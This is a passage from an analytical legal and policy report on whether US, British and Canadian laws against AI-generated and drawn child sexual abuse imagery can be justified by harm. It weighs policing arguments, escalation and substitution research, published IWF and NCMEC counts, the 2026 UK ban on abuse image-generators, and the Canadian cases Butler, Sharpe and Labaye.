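Most of the concurrence concerns the argument from indistinguishability, which two justices had anticipated in 2002. Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, warned that technology would soon make it nearly impossible to enforce the laws against real abuse images. Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the government might one day be unable to prove that a picture showed a real child. In that case, he wrote, the government might have a compelling interest in banning "some narrow category" of lawful speech to enforce the laws against unlawful speech. Lee observes that, according to some experts, the government may already be in that position.

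This argument is about policing, and it does not rest on anything that a generated picture does to anyone. If investigators had a perfect detector that could instantly tell them whether a picture shows a real child, the argument would fail, although every generated picture would be exactly what it was before. The argument still appeals to harm in the end, because the children whose abusers escape are real and have interests of the most serious kind. But the man with the generated picture is not their abuser. The state would be restricting him because other people abuse children and investigators cannot tell real pictures from generated ones.

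Laws against realistic imitation banknotes work in much the same way. A fake note in a film-maker's drawer cheats no one, but the state restricts it because shopkeepers cannot tell it from a real one. Most people accept this restriction, but its burden on the film-maker is light, and he doesn't face years in prison or a sex offender's reputation. Anyone who argues from the needs of policing must also show that milder measures, such as the labels Mill proposed for poisons, would fail.

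The argument also combines two complaints, which support different rules. One is that investigators waste effort. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026) reports that the CyberTipline, the national reporting system that received Meta's report about Anderegg, took in roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023. Platforms have a legal duty to report abuse material, and Pfefferkorn expects them to pass on generated and real images without sorting them. Investigators would then spend time looking for invented children that they could have spent looking for real ones. But platforms report what people upload and send, and a picture that never leaves a laptop produces no report, so this complaint supports a ban on distribution far better than a ban on possession. It may even be the best harm-based defence of the line obscenity law draws between the two, though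 nobody gave that reason for drawing it in 1969.

The other complaint is that a defendant caught with real abuse images can claim at trial that a computer made them, and the concurrence notes that offenders may alter real pictures to look generated. This concern does apply to possession at home, but it fits Anderegg's own case poorly. The government concedes that his images show no actual child, and the messages that Meta reported included the sender's own account of generating them. Prosecutors would answer that they are worried about future defendants whose files come with no such account.

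The strength of that answer depends on how often such a defence succeeds. The concurrence cites evidence of growing strain on investigators, but no count of prosecutions that failed because jurors could not rule out that the images were artificial. The Senate report made a similar complaint in 2003, but conceded that hardly anyone could yet afford to make a convincing fake. Fakes are now cheap, so the complaint is much more plausible. But it is still a factual claim, and the government has had more than twenty years to gather evidence on it.

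Even if the facts turn out as prosecutors fear, they would not justify § 1466A as Congress wrote it, because Thomas's exception would cover only images that could pass for photographs, not Seaton's cartoons. The other half of the PROTECT Act fits that exception more closely. It lets prosecutors proceed against a lifelike image but lets the defendant go free if he shows that nobody used a real child. However, this makes the defendant prove his own innocence, which may be hard even for an honest man if he kept no record of where a file came from. A dishonest defendant may also forge such a record.

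## Does simulated abuse material lead to real abuse?

The argument from policing could justify a ban on pictures that might pass for photographs, but not on drawings. To justify banning all sexual images of invented children by the harm they cause, someone has to claim that such images lead people to abuse real children. American courts have twice found the government's evidence for this inadequate. Researchers have studied related questions since at least the early 1970s, mostly by looking at what happened when ordinary pornography or sexual images of real children became easier to get.

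### Escalation and substitution

The *escalation hypothesis* is that the material makes its users more likely to abuse a child, perhaps because it wears down their inhibitions or makes abuse seem normal. The *substitution hypothesis* is that it makes them less likely to do so, because it gives them an alternative. People often confuse two versions of substitution. A user might look at an invented image instead of abusing a child, or instead of looking at a picture of a real child. The Supreme Court had the second version in mind in 2002, when it supposed that virtual images would drive real ones off the market. That version could be true even if the first is false, and it would still matter, because real pictures involve both production harm and circulation harm.

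Escalation and substitution could also both occur, in different people. Suppose 1,000 men use invented images, which lead two of them to abuse a child and keep three others from doing so. The images would then reduce abuse overall while still causing some. Researchers could report substitution if they looked only at the total, or escalation if they interviewed the two men. A legislator needs to know the net effect and, if possible, what distinguishes the two men from the other three.

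It would be unethical to give the material to a random half of a group and count the crimes that followed. The best alternative is to compare similar people, or similar places, whose access to the material differs for reasons unrelated to sexual interest in children. If the escalation hypothesis is right, abuse should rise after access increases. If simulated images replace abuse, it should fall. If they replace real images, people who obtain them should look at fewer real ones, whether or not the amount of abuse changes.

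### Seven kinds of harm

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), by University of Kent researcher Ó Ciardha and child-safety specialists Buckley and Portnoff, argues that AI-generated material is harmful in many more ways than people assume. It lists seven categories of harm, which the table sorts by what each depends on.

| Category | What the harm depends on |
|---|---|
| Depicting real children | A real child whose face or past abuse appears in the image |
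| Youth access and peer exploitation | A real child, often a classmate of whoever made the image |
| Coercion, grooming and sexual extortion | A real child whom an offender manipulates, though the image may show an invented one |
| Impaired protection and detection | Investigators' ability to find real victims |
| Normalization and desensitization | Users' later conduct |
| Gateway to offending | Users' later conduct |
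| Incentivized production and profit | Largely buyers' later conduct, such as seeking out real material |

A ban limited to images of real children would address the first two rows and most extortion, since a blackmailer usually needs a picture that seems to show the child he is threatening. An offender can use a picture of an invented child to groom a real one, but the law can punish him for showing it to the real child. So the case against wholly invented images depends on the last three rows, apart from the burden on investigators.

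The gateway category covers two routes into offending. In the first, a person grows used to legal adult pornography and moves on to more extreme material. The paper calls this escalation, using the word in a narrower sense than this report does. In the second, a man who has long been attracted to children, but whose conscience or fear of prison has held him back, starts using synthetic images because they seem safe. He tells himself that no one is hurt, and over time he stops holding back.

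The second route is psychologically plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who view abuse images tend to play down the harm rather than openly approve of abuse, but they acknowledge that little evidence links such beliefs to offending. They also cite a 2024 report that some forum users discussed showing AI-generated images to people who had not offended, as a "gateway" to the real thing. Those users may be right that this works, but their plans are not evidence of what happens to the people they approach.

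### The argument for a substitute

Moen and Sterri, philosophers then at the University of Oslo, defend the opposite view in *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* (2018). They start from the claim that sexual contact with children is wrong because it exposes them to a high risk of serious harm. They think this also explains why a child's apparent consent does not count. An image made without any child does not create that risk directly, so a critic needs a different objection. They spend longest on the objection they call the "triggering argument", which is the worry about escalation.

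Moen and Sterri offer evidence against the claim that simulated abuse material leads to real abuse. In one internet survey of men attracted to boys, 84% of respondents said that such material was a useful substitute for contact. James Cantor, a psychologist who works with offenders, told an interviewer that men offend when they feel most desperate, and that blocking harmless outlets makes them more so. Moen and Sterri also cite studies of whole countries. They conclude that the research shows "a clear tendency" towards less abuse where substitutes are available, and that using wholly simulated material can be morally permissible. They suggest that governments experiment with legal access, perhaps for people who register with a psychiatrist.

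The survey should count for very little. Its respondents had an obvious interest in giving that answer, and Moen and Sterri themselves warn that such men may misremember or misunderstand their own behaviour. Cantor has no such interest, but clinicians mostly meet men who have offended or fear they will. So the argument depends mainly on the national studies, of which the Czech one is probably the best known.

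Communist Czechoslovakia banned all pornography, and the ban ended when the regime fell at the end of 1989. Milton Diamond, Eva Jozifkova and Petr Weiss compared Czech police records from the roughly fifteen years before the change with records from the eighteen years after it, when possessing even pornographic images of real children was not a crime. Reports of child sexual abuse dropped immediately, then rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998 before falling again. Reports of robbery and non-sexual murder rose over the same period, so the fall was not part of a general decline in crime.

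However, reports of child abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Their main statistical test compared the average number of reports before 1989 with the average afterwards. When reports are already falling, the later average will usually be lower even if nothing important happened in between. A better test would measure whether reports fell faster than the earlier trend predicted, and because reports rose in the 1990s, it is far from obvious that they did.

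Besides the supply of pornography, the end of communism changed police forces, families, the economy and perhaps people's willingness to report abuse. The researchers attribute the later rise in reports partly to a campaign against child prostitution and partly to false accusations in divorce cases. If they are right, the number of reports can rise without any change in how much abuse men commit at home, and it can also fall without one.

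The study also did not measure how much child abuse material people saw. It estimated the supply of pornography from magazine sales and internet connections, and distributing material involving children could still be punished. At most, the study suggests that a country can legalise pornography in general without an increase in reported abuse. Any images of real children that circulated had also required abuse to make. The researchers did not approve of using real children and suggested that artificial material might be used instead, but they had no data on it.

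Moen and Sterri write that they know of no study showing the opposite correlation, but the footnote to that sentence describes one. It found a possible causal link between the spread of broadband in Norway and sex crimes, including child abuse. Broadband arrived in different places at different times, which allows a better comparison than a revolution that affects everyone at once. The study is still poor evidence about invented images, since broadband also makes it easier to contact children and meet strangers, but it does count against the "clear tendency". Moen and Sterri criticise the philosopher John Danaher for calling the research "mixed", but his seems the better reading.

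### Why studies of convicted offenders cannot settle it

People who believe in escalation often point out that many men convicted of having abuse images have also abused children. The best American figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes sentencing guidelines. In 2012 it reported that about one in three people sentenced for possessing, receiving or distributing abuse images had engaged in other criminal, sexually dangerous behaviour. Its *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) examined 1,340 such cases from the 2019 fiscal year and found "aggravating sexual conduct" in 48.0% of them, up from 35.1% in 2010. The category includes offences without physical contact, so 48.0% is not the proportion who had touched a child.

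The Commission collected these figures to inform sentencing, and they are useful for that, but they do not show that images cause abuse. The 2021 figure counts misconduct that took place before the image offence or at the same time, so some of the men may have abused a child before they ever looked at an image. Others may have a sexual interest in children that led them both to look at images and to commit abuse.

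The figures are also distorted because men who have abused a child are more likely to be caught. Suppose that 1,000 men have such images and that 50 of them have abused a child. Police catch 20 of those 50, often because a child has spoken up, but only 20 of the other 950. Half of the convicted men are then abusers, compared with one in twenty of all the men with images. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the increase since 2010. Offenders may have become more dangerous, or prosecutors with too many cases may have concentrated on the worst ones.

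People who believe that such material substitutes for real abuse also cite figures with similar faults. The Commission also tracked 1,093 image offenders who left prison or began probation in 2015. Within three years, police had rearrested 27.6% of them, but only 47 people, or 4.3%, for a sex offence. This low rate is weak evidence for substitution because courts had already punished all of these people, three years is a short time, and much abuse never leads to an arrest. The rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison group of similar men who had never seen such images.

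In a Swiss study that Moen and Sterri cite, Jérôme Endrass and colleagues followed, for six years, people charged with possessing abuse images. Endrass and colleagues concluded that viewing the images was not in itself a risk factor for physical abuse, at least among people who had never committed it before. Following people forward in time gives better evidence than counting what they did earlier. But everyone in the study had already been caught, which may have changed how they behaved.

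One way around this problem is to ask users whom the police have not caught. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Tegan Insoll and others, who put anonymous questions in several languages to users of abuse material on the dark web. Respondents who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children, and a substantial share feared that their viewing would lead them to do worse. That fear should be taken seriously, and the survey is better evidence for escalation than the conviction figures. But it questioned each person only once, and someone who already wants to approach children may view more material for that reason. The respondents were also volunteers, and the survey asked about abuse material in general rather than images of children who do not exist.

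In 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues described research on AI-generated material as "still emerging". Most of the studies they cite on escalation predate modern image generators. Applying those results to AI-generated images assumes that an image's origin makes no difference to how users respond, and Moen and Sterri must assume the same to apply the Czech results. That may be true, but knowing that no child suffered might also allow a hesitant man to start looking, in which case AI-generated images could be more dangerous than images of real abuse.

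### The reply to Moen and Sterri

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply to Moen and Sterri. They argue that AI-generated material is not separate from the abuse of real children, because developers have trained some widely used models on abuse images and because users make pictures of identifiable children. They add that teenagers now use the same tools on their classmates. These harms are serious, but they do not refute an argument about images that depict nobody real and come from a model trained without abuse images.

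Their point about customisation is more relevant. When Moen and Sterri wrote in 2018, a person looking for a substitute was limited to what someone else had drawn or rendered. A person with an image generator can ask for something more violent each time, so if users do build up a tolerance, they can keep getting more extreme material. The authors also reject the comparison with supplying drugs to addicts in measured doses, since people use generated images privately, without supervision and in unlimited quantities. Both points are strong reasons not to leave the material freely available.

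These points count less against the psychiatrist's register, which would be a kind of supervision. The two sides are closer here than they seem. Ó Ciardha and colleagues allow that a "carefully controlled" form of synthetic material, unlike AI-generated abuse material as it now exists, might help some individuals avoid offending. They would first want to know whether the benefit is sexual or comes from meeting a need for companionship. Moen and Sterri, on the other side, don't want such material "sold over the counter".

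The remaining dispute is largely about which side has the burden of proof, and because the research is so weak, that side is likely to lose. Ó Ciardha and colleagues hold that the claim of harmlessness is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. Moen and Sterri treat the material as permissible unless there are convincing arguments against it.

### What the published counts measure

Newspapers and campaigners more often cite the amount of AI-generated material that people find or report. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation whose analysts look for abuse images and get them removed, recorded 449,298 such images in 2025, of which 4,586, or about 1%, were realistic AI-generated ones, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. AI videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse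 machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026).

The combined total of AI images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the IWF counted in the same way in both years, the number of still images must have fallen. But in October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, puts the half-year figure at 6,310 and the 2025 figure at 4,512, slightly lower than the image total given earlier.

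The American numbers are far larger because they count reports. The CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), received more than 400,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2025, compared with 4,700 in 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), the source of these figures, cautions that a report is a tip, not a victim or an image, and that many of the reports do not establish what part AI played. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) reports the increase along with a warning from Childlight, the child-safety institute behind the analysis, that limited data obscure the full scale of abuse.

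Both sets of figures measure volume, not how users behave afterwards. They are useful for deciding how many analysts to hire, and because some of the images show real children, part of the increase is harm already done. The IWF says that viewing such images can increase the risk of progressing to contact abuse. Its counts aren't evidence for or against that claim, because we would expect a rapid increase if the images were turning users into abusers, but also if users were switching to them from something worse.

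The counts are weak evidence against the second version of substitution, in which cheap fakes put the makers of real images out of business. If invented images were replacing real ones on a large scale, the amount of real material in circulation should be falling. Yet the IWF called 2025 the worst year on record for abuse material of all kinds, and 99% of the images it recorded were not AI-generated. The evidence is weak because analysts find more when they search harder and old pictures stay online for years.

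### How much evidence does a ban need?

The US Supreme Court set a high standard for evidence of harm in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Court rejected the state's argument that it did not have to prove that the games cause harm because legislators may make a reasonable prediction when studies conflict. A state that restricts protected speech because of its content must identify an actual problem and show that the restriction is necessary to solve it. The state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

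California's studies mostly found correlations. The effects were also small, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. The state's own expert had found similar effects from cartoons. Justice Breyer, who dissented, thought judges were badly placed to choose between rival experts and that the Court should have deferred to the legislature.

The evidence about abuse material would also fail this test. It is largely correlational, and most of it concerns pictures of real children. In the 2002 case on virtual images, the Court called the causal link between the images and abuse "contingent and indirect" (quoted in Malamuth and Huppin, 2007), and no study described here shows a much more direct link. But American law requires such proof only for restrictions on speech that the First Amendment protects, which does not include obscene images.

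*Brown* may set the wrong standard here, because the stakes are different. The games might have made some teenagers more aggressive, whereas the risk with these images is the rape of a child. On a precautionary standard, a government may act on a reasonable suspicion when the possible harm is grave and the restriction does little harm, just as people evacuate a building that may be on fire without waiting for proof. Most sexual images of invented children have little value to weigh against even a small chance of abuse, although a ban that included drawings and written stories could also prohibit some serious work.

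Precaution seems to support both banning the images and allowing them. If there is a 10% chance that they cause abuse and a 10% chance that they prevent it, either choice puts children at risk. Someone who appeals to precaution therefore needs a reason to take one risk more seriously than the other. One possible reason is that a legislature can repeal a bad law, but nobody can recall images and models once they have spread. This is a good argument against open distribution but a much weaker one against a drawing that never leaves its owner's house. Repealing a mistaken law also doesn't give back the years someone spent in prison under it.

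The standard of evidence should also depend on the kind of restriction. A state needs less evidence to keep such material out of shops than to imprison someone for owning it. It should need even less to fund treatment for men who fear they will offend, which would be worth doing whichever hypothesis is true.

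## Britain and Canada: bans on invented images defended as preventing harm

Britain banned the possession of some realistic pornography in 2008 and of some drawings in 2009. Ministers said the bans would prevent harm, although the government acknowledged in its consultation papers that little research supported either one. Canada's Supreme Court had given the same reason for obscenity law in 1992, but it later became much stricter about proof of harm. The laws in both countries can apply even when there is no real victim.

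### Two British possession offences

The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 made it a crime to possess an "extreme pornographic image". Until then, British obscenity law had mostly punished people who published or sold material. Under the new offence, the image must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. It must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must explicitly and realistically show an act from a short list that includes life-threatening violence and sexual acts with animals. Parliament added rape to the list in 2015.

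An image can meet the Act's test even if nobody was hurt, because the test is whether a reasonable person looking at the image would think the people in it were real. Images of actors pretending can meet it, as can AI-generated images of two realistic but invented people. Index on Censorship, a free-speech organisation, objected to an earlier wording that covered anything that "is or appears to be real". It expected the law to apply to consensual sadomasochism and to make people nervous about buying feature films.

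The final Act exempts films that the British Board of Film Classification has passed, but not scenes extracted from them for sexual arousal. It also gives a defence to people who took part in the act shown, provided nobody suffered harm they hadn't consented to. A couple may therefore keep some films of themselves. A man who generates the same scene with two invented people cannot use this defence, because the act never took place and so he couldn't have taken part in it.

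The 2008 offence did not cover drawings, but the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* created a separate offence of possessing a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must be pornographic and obscene, in much the same senses as in the 2008 offence, and must have sexual content of a kind the Act lists. The child can be imaginary, and the Act makes no exception for people who made the image themselves.

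The 2009 offence doesn't cover photographs or "pseudo-photographs" (images that look like photographs), because an older and harsher law covers both. The CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, tells its lawyers to ask whether an image would look like a photograph if printed. British prosecutors therefore mostly consider what the picture looks like, whereas American courts start by asking whether there is a real child. In Britain, a lifelike image of a child who never existed falls under the same law as a record of real abuse. Tracings of photographs are also outside the 2009 offence, even if they look like drawings.

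### What ministers said about harm

The 2008 law was largely a response to the 2003 murder of Jane Longhurst by a man who used violent pornography. A 2005 consultation paper called such material "abhorrent", "degrading" and "repugnant", according to Index on Censorship, and the minister Paul Goggins described it as "extremely offensive to the vast majority" of people. The paper also suggested that the material might encourage an interest in violent sex, but acknowledged that there was too little evidence for firm conclusions about its long-term effects.

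A government-commissioned review reported in 2007 that extreme pornography had harmful effects on some men, particularly those already prone to aggression. It found similar but weaker effects from some pornography that the ban would not cover. The review therefore gave some support to the claim of harm, but less to Parliament's choice of which images to ban. If the aim was to prevent violence, it is also odd to make jurors decide whether an image is disgusting, because a disgusting image could have no effect on anyone, and an image could encourage violence without disgusting most people. If Parliament wanted the disgust test to keep trivial cases out of court, a test of dangerousness would have done that more directly.

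The government gave similar reasons for banning drawings. CYP Now's *Consultation of the week* reports the Home Office's concern that the images would encourage men to abuse real children and help them groom victims. Police and children's organisations said officers often found such images alongside photographs during raids, according to Pinsent Masons' *Government proposes expanded child porn definitions*. The Internet Watch Foundation noted in its consultation response, *Non-Photographic Visual Depictions*, that many commercial sites promoted drawings as legal. It thought offenders were interested in both drawings and photographs.

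As with the American conviction figures, owning both kinds of picture doesn't show that one leads to anything worse. In the consultation paper, the Home Office said it was "unaware of any specific research" into whether the images led to offences against children. It relied instead on what police and welfare groups felt.

The Home Office chose a maximum sentence of three years to rank the offence below possessing photographs of real abuse. That ranking fits a concern with harm, but British law, like § 1466A, allows the same sentence for a lifelike image of an invented child as for a photograph of a real one. In a 2008 announcement reproduced in Scoop's *UK To Make All Obscene Images Of Children Illegal*, the government said it was targeting obscene images that "have no place in our society", not art or pornographic cartoons in general. That is a judgment about what a decent society should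 tolerate. Many people would agree with it, and it would be just as persuasive if the images had no effect on offending.

### Morals as a stated aim

British governments can admit to moral reasons for a restriction more easily than American governments can. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom, allows a state to limit privacy and free expression to protect morals, if the limit is necessary and proportionate.

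The government used that freedom when it proposed a ban on pornography in which adults pretend to be under sixteen. Its human-rights memorandum, the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), lists "the protection of morals" first among its aims, followed by preventing crime and protecting other people's rights. The memorandum says that such images could normalise sex with children, and that viewing them may lead people to images of real abuse. But it says there is "limited evidence" on whether they lead directly to abuse.

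The Home Office also argues that the ban covers only portrayals of acts that are illegal in real life. That can't justify the ban by itself, since crime films portray illegal acts too. The Home Office would also have to argue that making this particular crime sexually exciting is wrong or dangerous. The offence excludes fanciful portrayals, such as an adult in a nappy pretending to be a baby, and this exclusion seems sensible on either view.

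People who took part in the act may keep their own images, provided everyone was actually at least sixteen and nobody suffered non-consensual harm. The Home Office explains that privately possessing one's own image does not involve the "core harm" of such material spreading into the mainstream. But the offence punishes other people for private possession. The market argument from Osborne might justify punishing possession of commercial pornography, but not of an image that someone generates and never shares.

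The case for a related ban on pornography that shows strangulation is stronger. The Home Office's memorandum *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), from the previous autumn, cites evidence that young people copy what they see and that pornography is making strangulation a normal part of sex. Copying strangulation is dangerous even if the person on screen was acting, so the argument is recognisably about harm that the images lead to. It is also partly paternalistic, because some of the people the ban would protect agree to be strangled.

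### Banning the tool

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, after these and many other amendments. It also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse). The official text lists both this offence and the one about pretended under-sixteens as not yet in force.

A ban on a tool applies earlier than a ban on an image, because a person can commit the new offence before generating any pictures, just as carrying housebreaking tools can be a crime before any break-in. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, points out that without a separate offence, a person who designs such a system might be liable only as an accomplice to what its users do. Under the new law, a prosecutor can rely on the tool itself and does not need to connect the designer to a user's crime.

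The tool's connection with harm is less direct than that of its pictures, because a person has to use the tool before anyone can misuse the pictures. But banning the tool interferes less with expression, because people don't read or view a model, and one adapted specifically for abuse images has few innocent uses. Such a model resembles the poison that Mill would have banned if people bought it only to commit murder.

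The tool can also involve real children even when its pictures do not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train models on large collections of abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and the Internet Watch Foundation found a page linking to models that featured 128 named victims. A law against those models could rest entirely on harm to the children whose images went into them, but the offence doesn't require such training. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland it also covers tools for making prohibited drawings, so it could apply to a model trained only on cartoons. The Scottish version covers only tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs.

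Here are the maximum prison sentences for possession in England and Wales.

| What the person possesses | Must a real person appear in it? | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of real child abuse | Yes | 5 years |
| A lifelike image of an invented child | No | 5 years |
| A prohibited drawing of an invented child | No | 3 years |
| A realistic extreme pornographic image | No | 2 or 3 years, depending on the act |
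| A tool made to generate child abuse images | No | 5 years, once in force |

Someone who possesses a tool for making prohibited drawings could therefore face a longer sentence than someone who possesses the drawings. The longer sentence is easier to defend if they supply the tool to other people than if they only keep it on their own computer, since a single model can produce any number of pictures for any number of users.

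The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who adapt models specifically for abuse. The Act's wording is "made or adapted for use", which probably excludes a general image generator that somebody misuses, though courts will have to decide borderline cases. A similar ban on tools for making intimate images of real people has been in force since 29 June 2026. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) says this ban applies whether or not the people shown consent. But developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The child abuse offence has no such defence, because a child cannot consent.

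The Act also widens the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to include guides to making abuse images, even prohibited drawings. It lets the government authorise people to test whether AI systems can produce illegal material, because a responsible company might otherwise commit a crime by checking.

### Butler: obscenity as harm to society

Canada's Criminal Code defined a publication as obscene if a dominant characteristic was the "undue exploitation of sex", alone or together with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. Donald Butler, who sold and rented sexual videos in Winnipeg, argued that this law violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In *R v Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court agreed that the law limited free expression but upheld it.

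Justice John Sopinka, writing for the majority, held that the state could not enforce a standard of sexual morality merely because it was conventional. He upheld the law by reading it as aimed at "the avoidance of harm to society". By harm he meant that the material predisposes people to antisocial acts, such as men mistreating women.

On this reading, depictions of explicit sex with violence would almost always be obscene. Depictions of explicit sex that was degrading or dehumanising could be obscene if they created a substantial risk of harm. Other depictions of explicit sex between adults would usually be legal. The performers' consent did not settle whether a scene was degrading, and Sopinka thought their apparent consent could sometimes make the scene more degrading.

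Judges would still consult community standards, but would ask what Canadians would tolerate other people seeing, given the likely harm. Sopinka admitted that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to prove, but he thought it reasonable to presume that images change people's attitudes and beliefs. He required only that Parliament have a reasoned apprehension of harm. The American Supreme Court later took the opposite view of uncertainty about harm when it struck down California's restrictions on violent games.

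The Canadian ban covered people who made, sold or distributed obscene material, but not adults who merely kept it at home.

### Sharpe: drawings, stories and diaries

In 1993 Canada passed a separate law on child pornography that did punish private possession. It covered pictures of anyone who was, or was "depicted as", under eighteen, and writing that advocated or counselled sexual crimes against children. Police found photographs and stories in the possession of Robin Sharpe, who also wrote stories himself. Courts in British Columbia struck down the ban on possession, but the Supreme Court restored most of it in *R v Sharpe* (2001).

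Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin held that the law covered imaginary people, including those in drawings. She again required only a reasoned apprehension of harm. She accepted that the material could reinforce offenders' distorted beliefs, fuel their fantasies and help them groom children, though she found stronger evidence for some of these effects than for others.

But McLachlin read two exceptions into the law. One protects written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use, such as a diary or a sketchbook. The other protects private recordings that a person made or appears in, provided the sexual activity was lawful, and might cover a teenage couple. She wrote that a ban on private works of one's own making "regulates expression where it borders on thought". Such works also add little to the danger to children. The exceptions apply to making the material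 as well as possessing it, whereas in America Anderegg may have a right to keep a picture but not to make it.

At Sharpe's second trial, the judge convicted him over photographs but acquitted him over his stories. In 2005 Canada's Parliament widened the law to cover writing that mainly describes sexual crimes against children for a sexual purpose. It also replaced the defence of artistic merit with a narrower one, which requires a legitimate purpose and no undue risk of harm to children. Prosecutors later charged Yvan Godbout, a Quebec horror novelist, over a retelling of *Hansel and Gretel* that included a scene of abuse. A judge acquitted him in 2020 and found the wider definition unconstitutional. The British offence of 2009 covers images but not stories, so a British reader could keep Godbout's novel without committing that offence.

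### Labaye: a stricter test

*R v Labaye* (2005) concerned indecent conduct, not images. Jean-Paul Labaye ran a private club in Montreal where members had group sex behind a locked door. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and replaced the community standard of tolerance with a test of harm. It listed three kinds of harm that could make conduct indecent:

- confronting members of the public with conduct that seriously interferes with their autonomy;
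- predisposing other people to antisocial behaviour;
- physically or psychologically injuring the people who take part.

The conduct must also threaten a value that the constitution or a similarly basic law recognises, and the harm must be serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. The activities in Labaye's club did not meet this standard because everyone there had chosen to attend, nobody else could see them, and there was no evidence that the members were becoming antisocial or suffering injury.

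Feinberg would not call everything on this list harm. The first item is close to his offense principle, particularly Simpson's account of captured attention. The third could be paternalistic, if it allows the state to protect adults from risks they have accepted. The second is ordinary downstream harm, for which the judges required much more evidence than in 1992. "Attitudes in themselves are not crimes," McLachlin wrote. Prosecutors would have to show that the conduct produced bad attitudes and that those attitudes created a real risk of antisocial behaviour.

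### Is harm to attitudes moralism under another name?

McLachlin's second requirement matters because a change of attitude is not yet a harm. A man who learns to despise women from degrading pornography does not set back any woman's interests until that attitude affects how he acts. If the state may punish whatever gives people bad attitudes, regardless of what those attitudes lead people to do, a legal moralist can describe almost any vice as harmful.

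Butler comes close to allowing this. Sopinka wrote that moral corruption and harm to society were "inextricably linked", because a certain kind of corruption leads to the harm. That prediction may be correct, but he allowed Parliament to act without showing that it was. Devlin wanted similar leeway for his claim that shared morality holds society together.

One way to find out why someone defends such a ban is to ask whether she would repeal it if a large, careful study found that readers of degrading material treat women no worse than other people do. A defender who would repeal it was worried about harm, while one who would keep it has a moral objection and would do better to say so.

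The word "degrading" also makes it easy for officials to act on their own distaste. Soon after Butler, Ontario prosecutors won a case against a Toronto bookshop over a lesbian magazine. In 2000 the Supreme Court found that customs officers had unfairly targeted a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver. The officers had begun seizing its books before Butler was decided in 1992, and they continued despite the ruling's new language of harm.

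British supporters of the offence on image generators also mix the two kinds of reason. One of them, quoted by PoliticsHome, rejected the idea that AI abuse is a "victimless crime". She listed three groups of real victims: people whose images offenders use, people whom offenders force to watch, and abused children whom investigators miss among the fakes. She also said that normalising sexual violence against children "poisons relationships", which could be a prediction about behaviour or a complaint about attitudes.

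### Damage to a group's equal standing

The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, which intervened in Butler, made an argument that better answers the charge of moralism. It argued, drawing heavily on the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that some pornography harms women by undermining their equality. On this view, material that presents women as fit for abuse can lower their standing as equals, even if no viewer goes on to assault anyone.

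Equal standing is plausibly an interest in Feinberg's sense, because a woman has a great deal to lose if employers, police officers and juries take her less seriously. She also has a right to equal treatment. If pornography leads people to take her less seriously, it harms her, and the state doesn't need to appeal to anybody's virtue to justify restricting it. The argument also explains why violent or degrading material might matter more than explicit material that treats the people in it as equals.

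This argument suits some rules much better than others. In a related argument about hate speech, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says that people need public assurance that others accept them as members of society in good standing. Posters and billboards can take that assurance away, but a picture on a private laptop cannot do so in the same way, since nobody else sees it. Millions of private pictures together could change how men treat women, but that is the earlier claim about attitudes and behaviour, which needs evidence.

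The argument also applies to material that nobody proposes to ban. An advertisement or sermon that portrays women as servants may damage their standing more than an obscure pornographic film does, because more people see it and take it seriously. A defender of the argument could accept this and propose restricting only the worst material, but she would need to explain why the worst material is always sexual.

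Three of the judges in Sharpe made a similar argument about children. They would have upheld the ban without exceptions, partly because they thought such material attacked the dignity and equality of children as a group. Children are less able than women to answer back, so their standing depends more on how adults see them. But it is hard to see how a diary that nobody else reads could lower that standing.

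### Alone with a model

Suppose a man in Vancouver runs an AI model on his own computer and asks it for a story that Canadian law would normally forbid. The characters are invented, and he shows the story to nobody. Would McLachlin's exception for private works protect him?

The man clearly keeps the story for personal use, but it is less clear that he created it "alone". If he had paid a novelist to write it, two people would have been involved and the exception would not apply. A model is not a second person, and a writer can use a word processor without losing the exception, but a model, unlike a word processor, contributes sentences. If the man wrote most of the story and used the model to fix his grammar, he has a good claim to be its author. If he typed one line and received ten pages, it looks more like he commissioned the story than wrote it.

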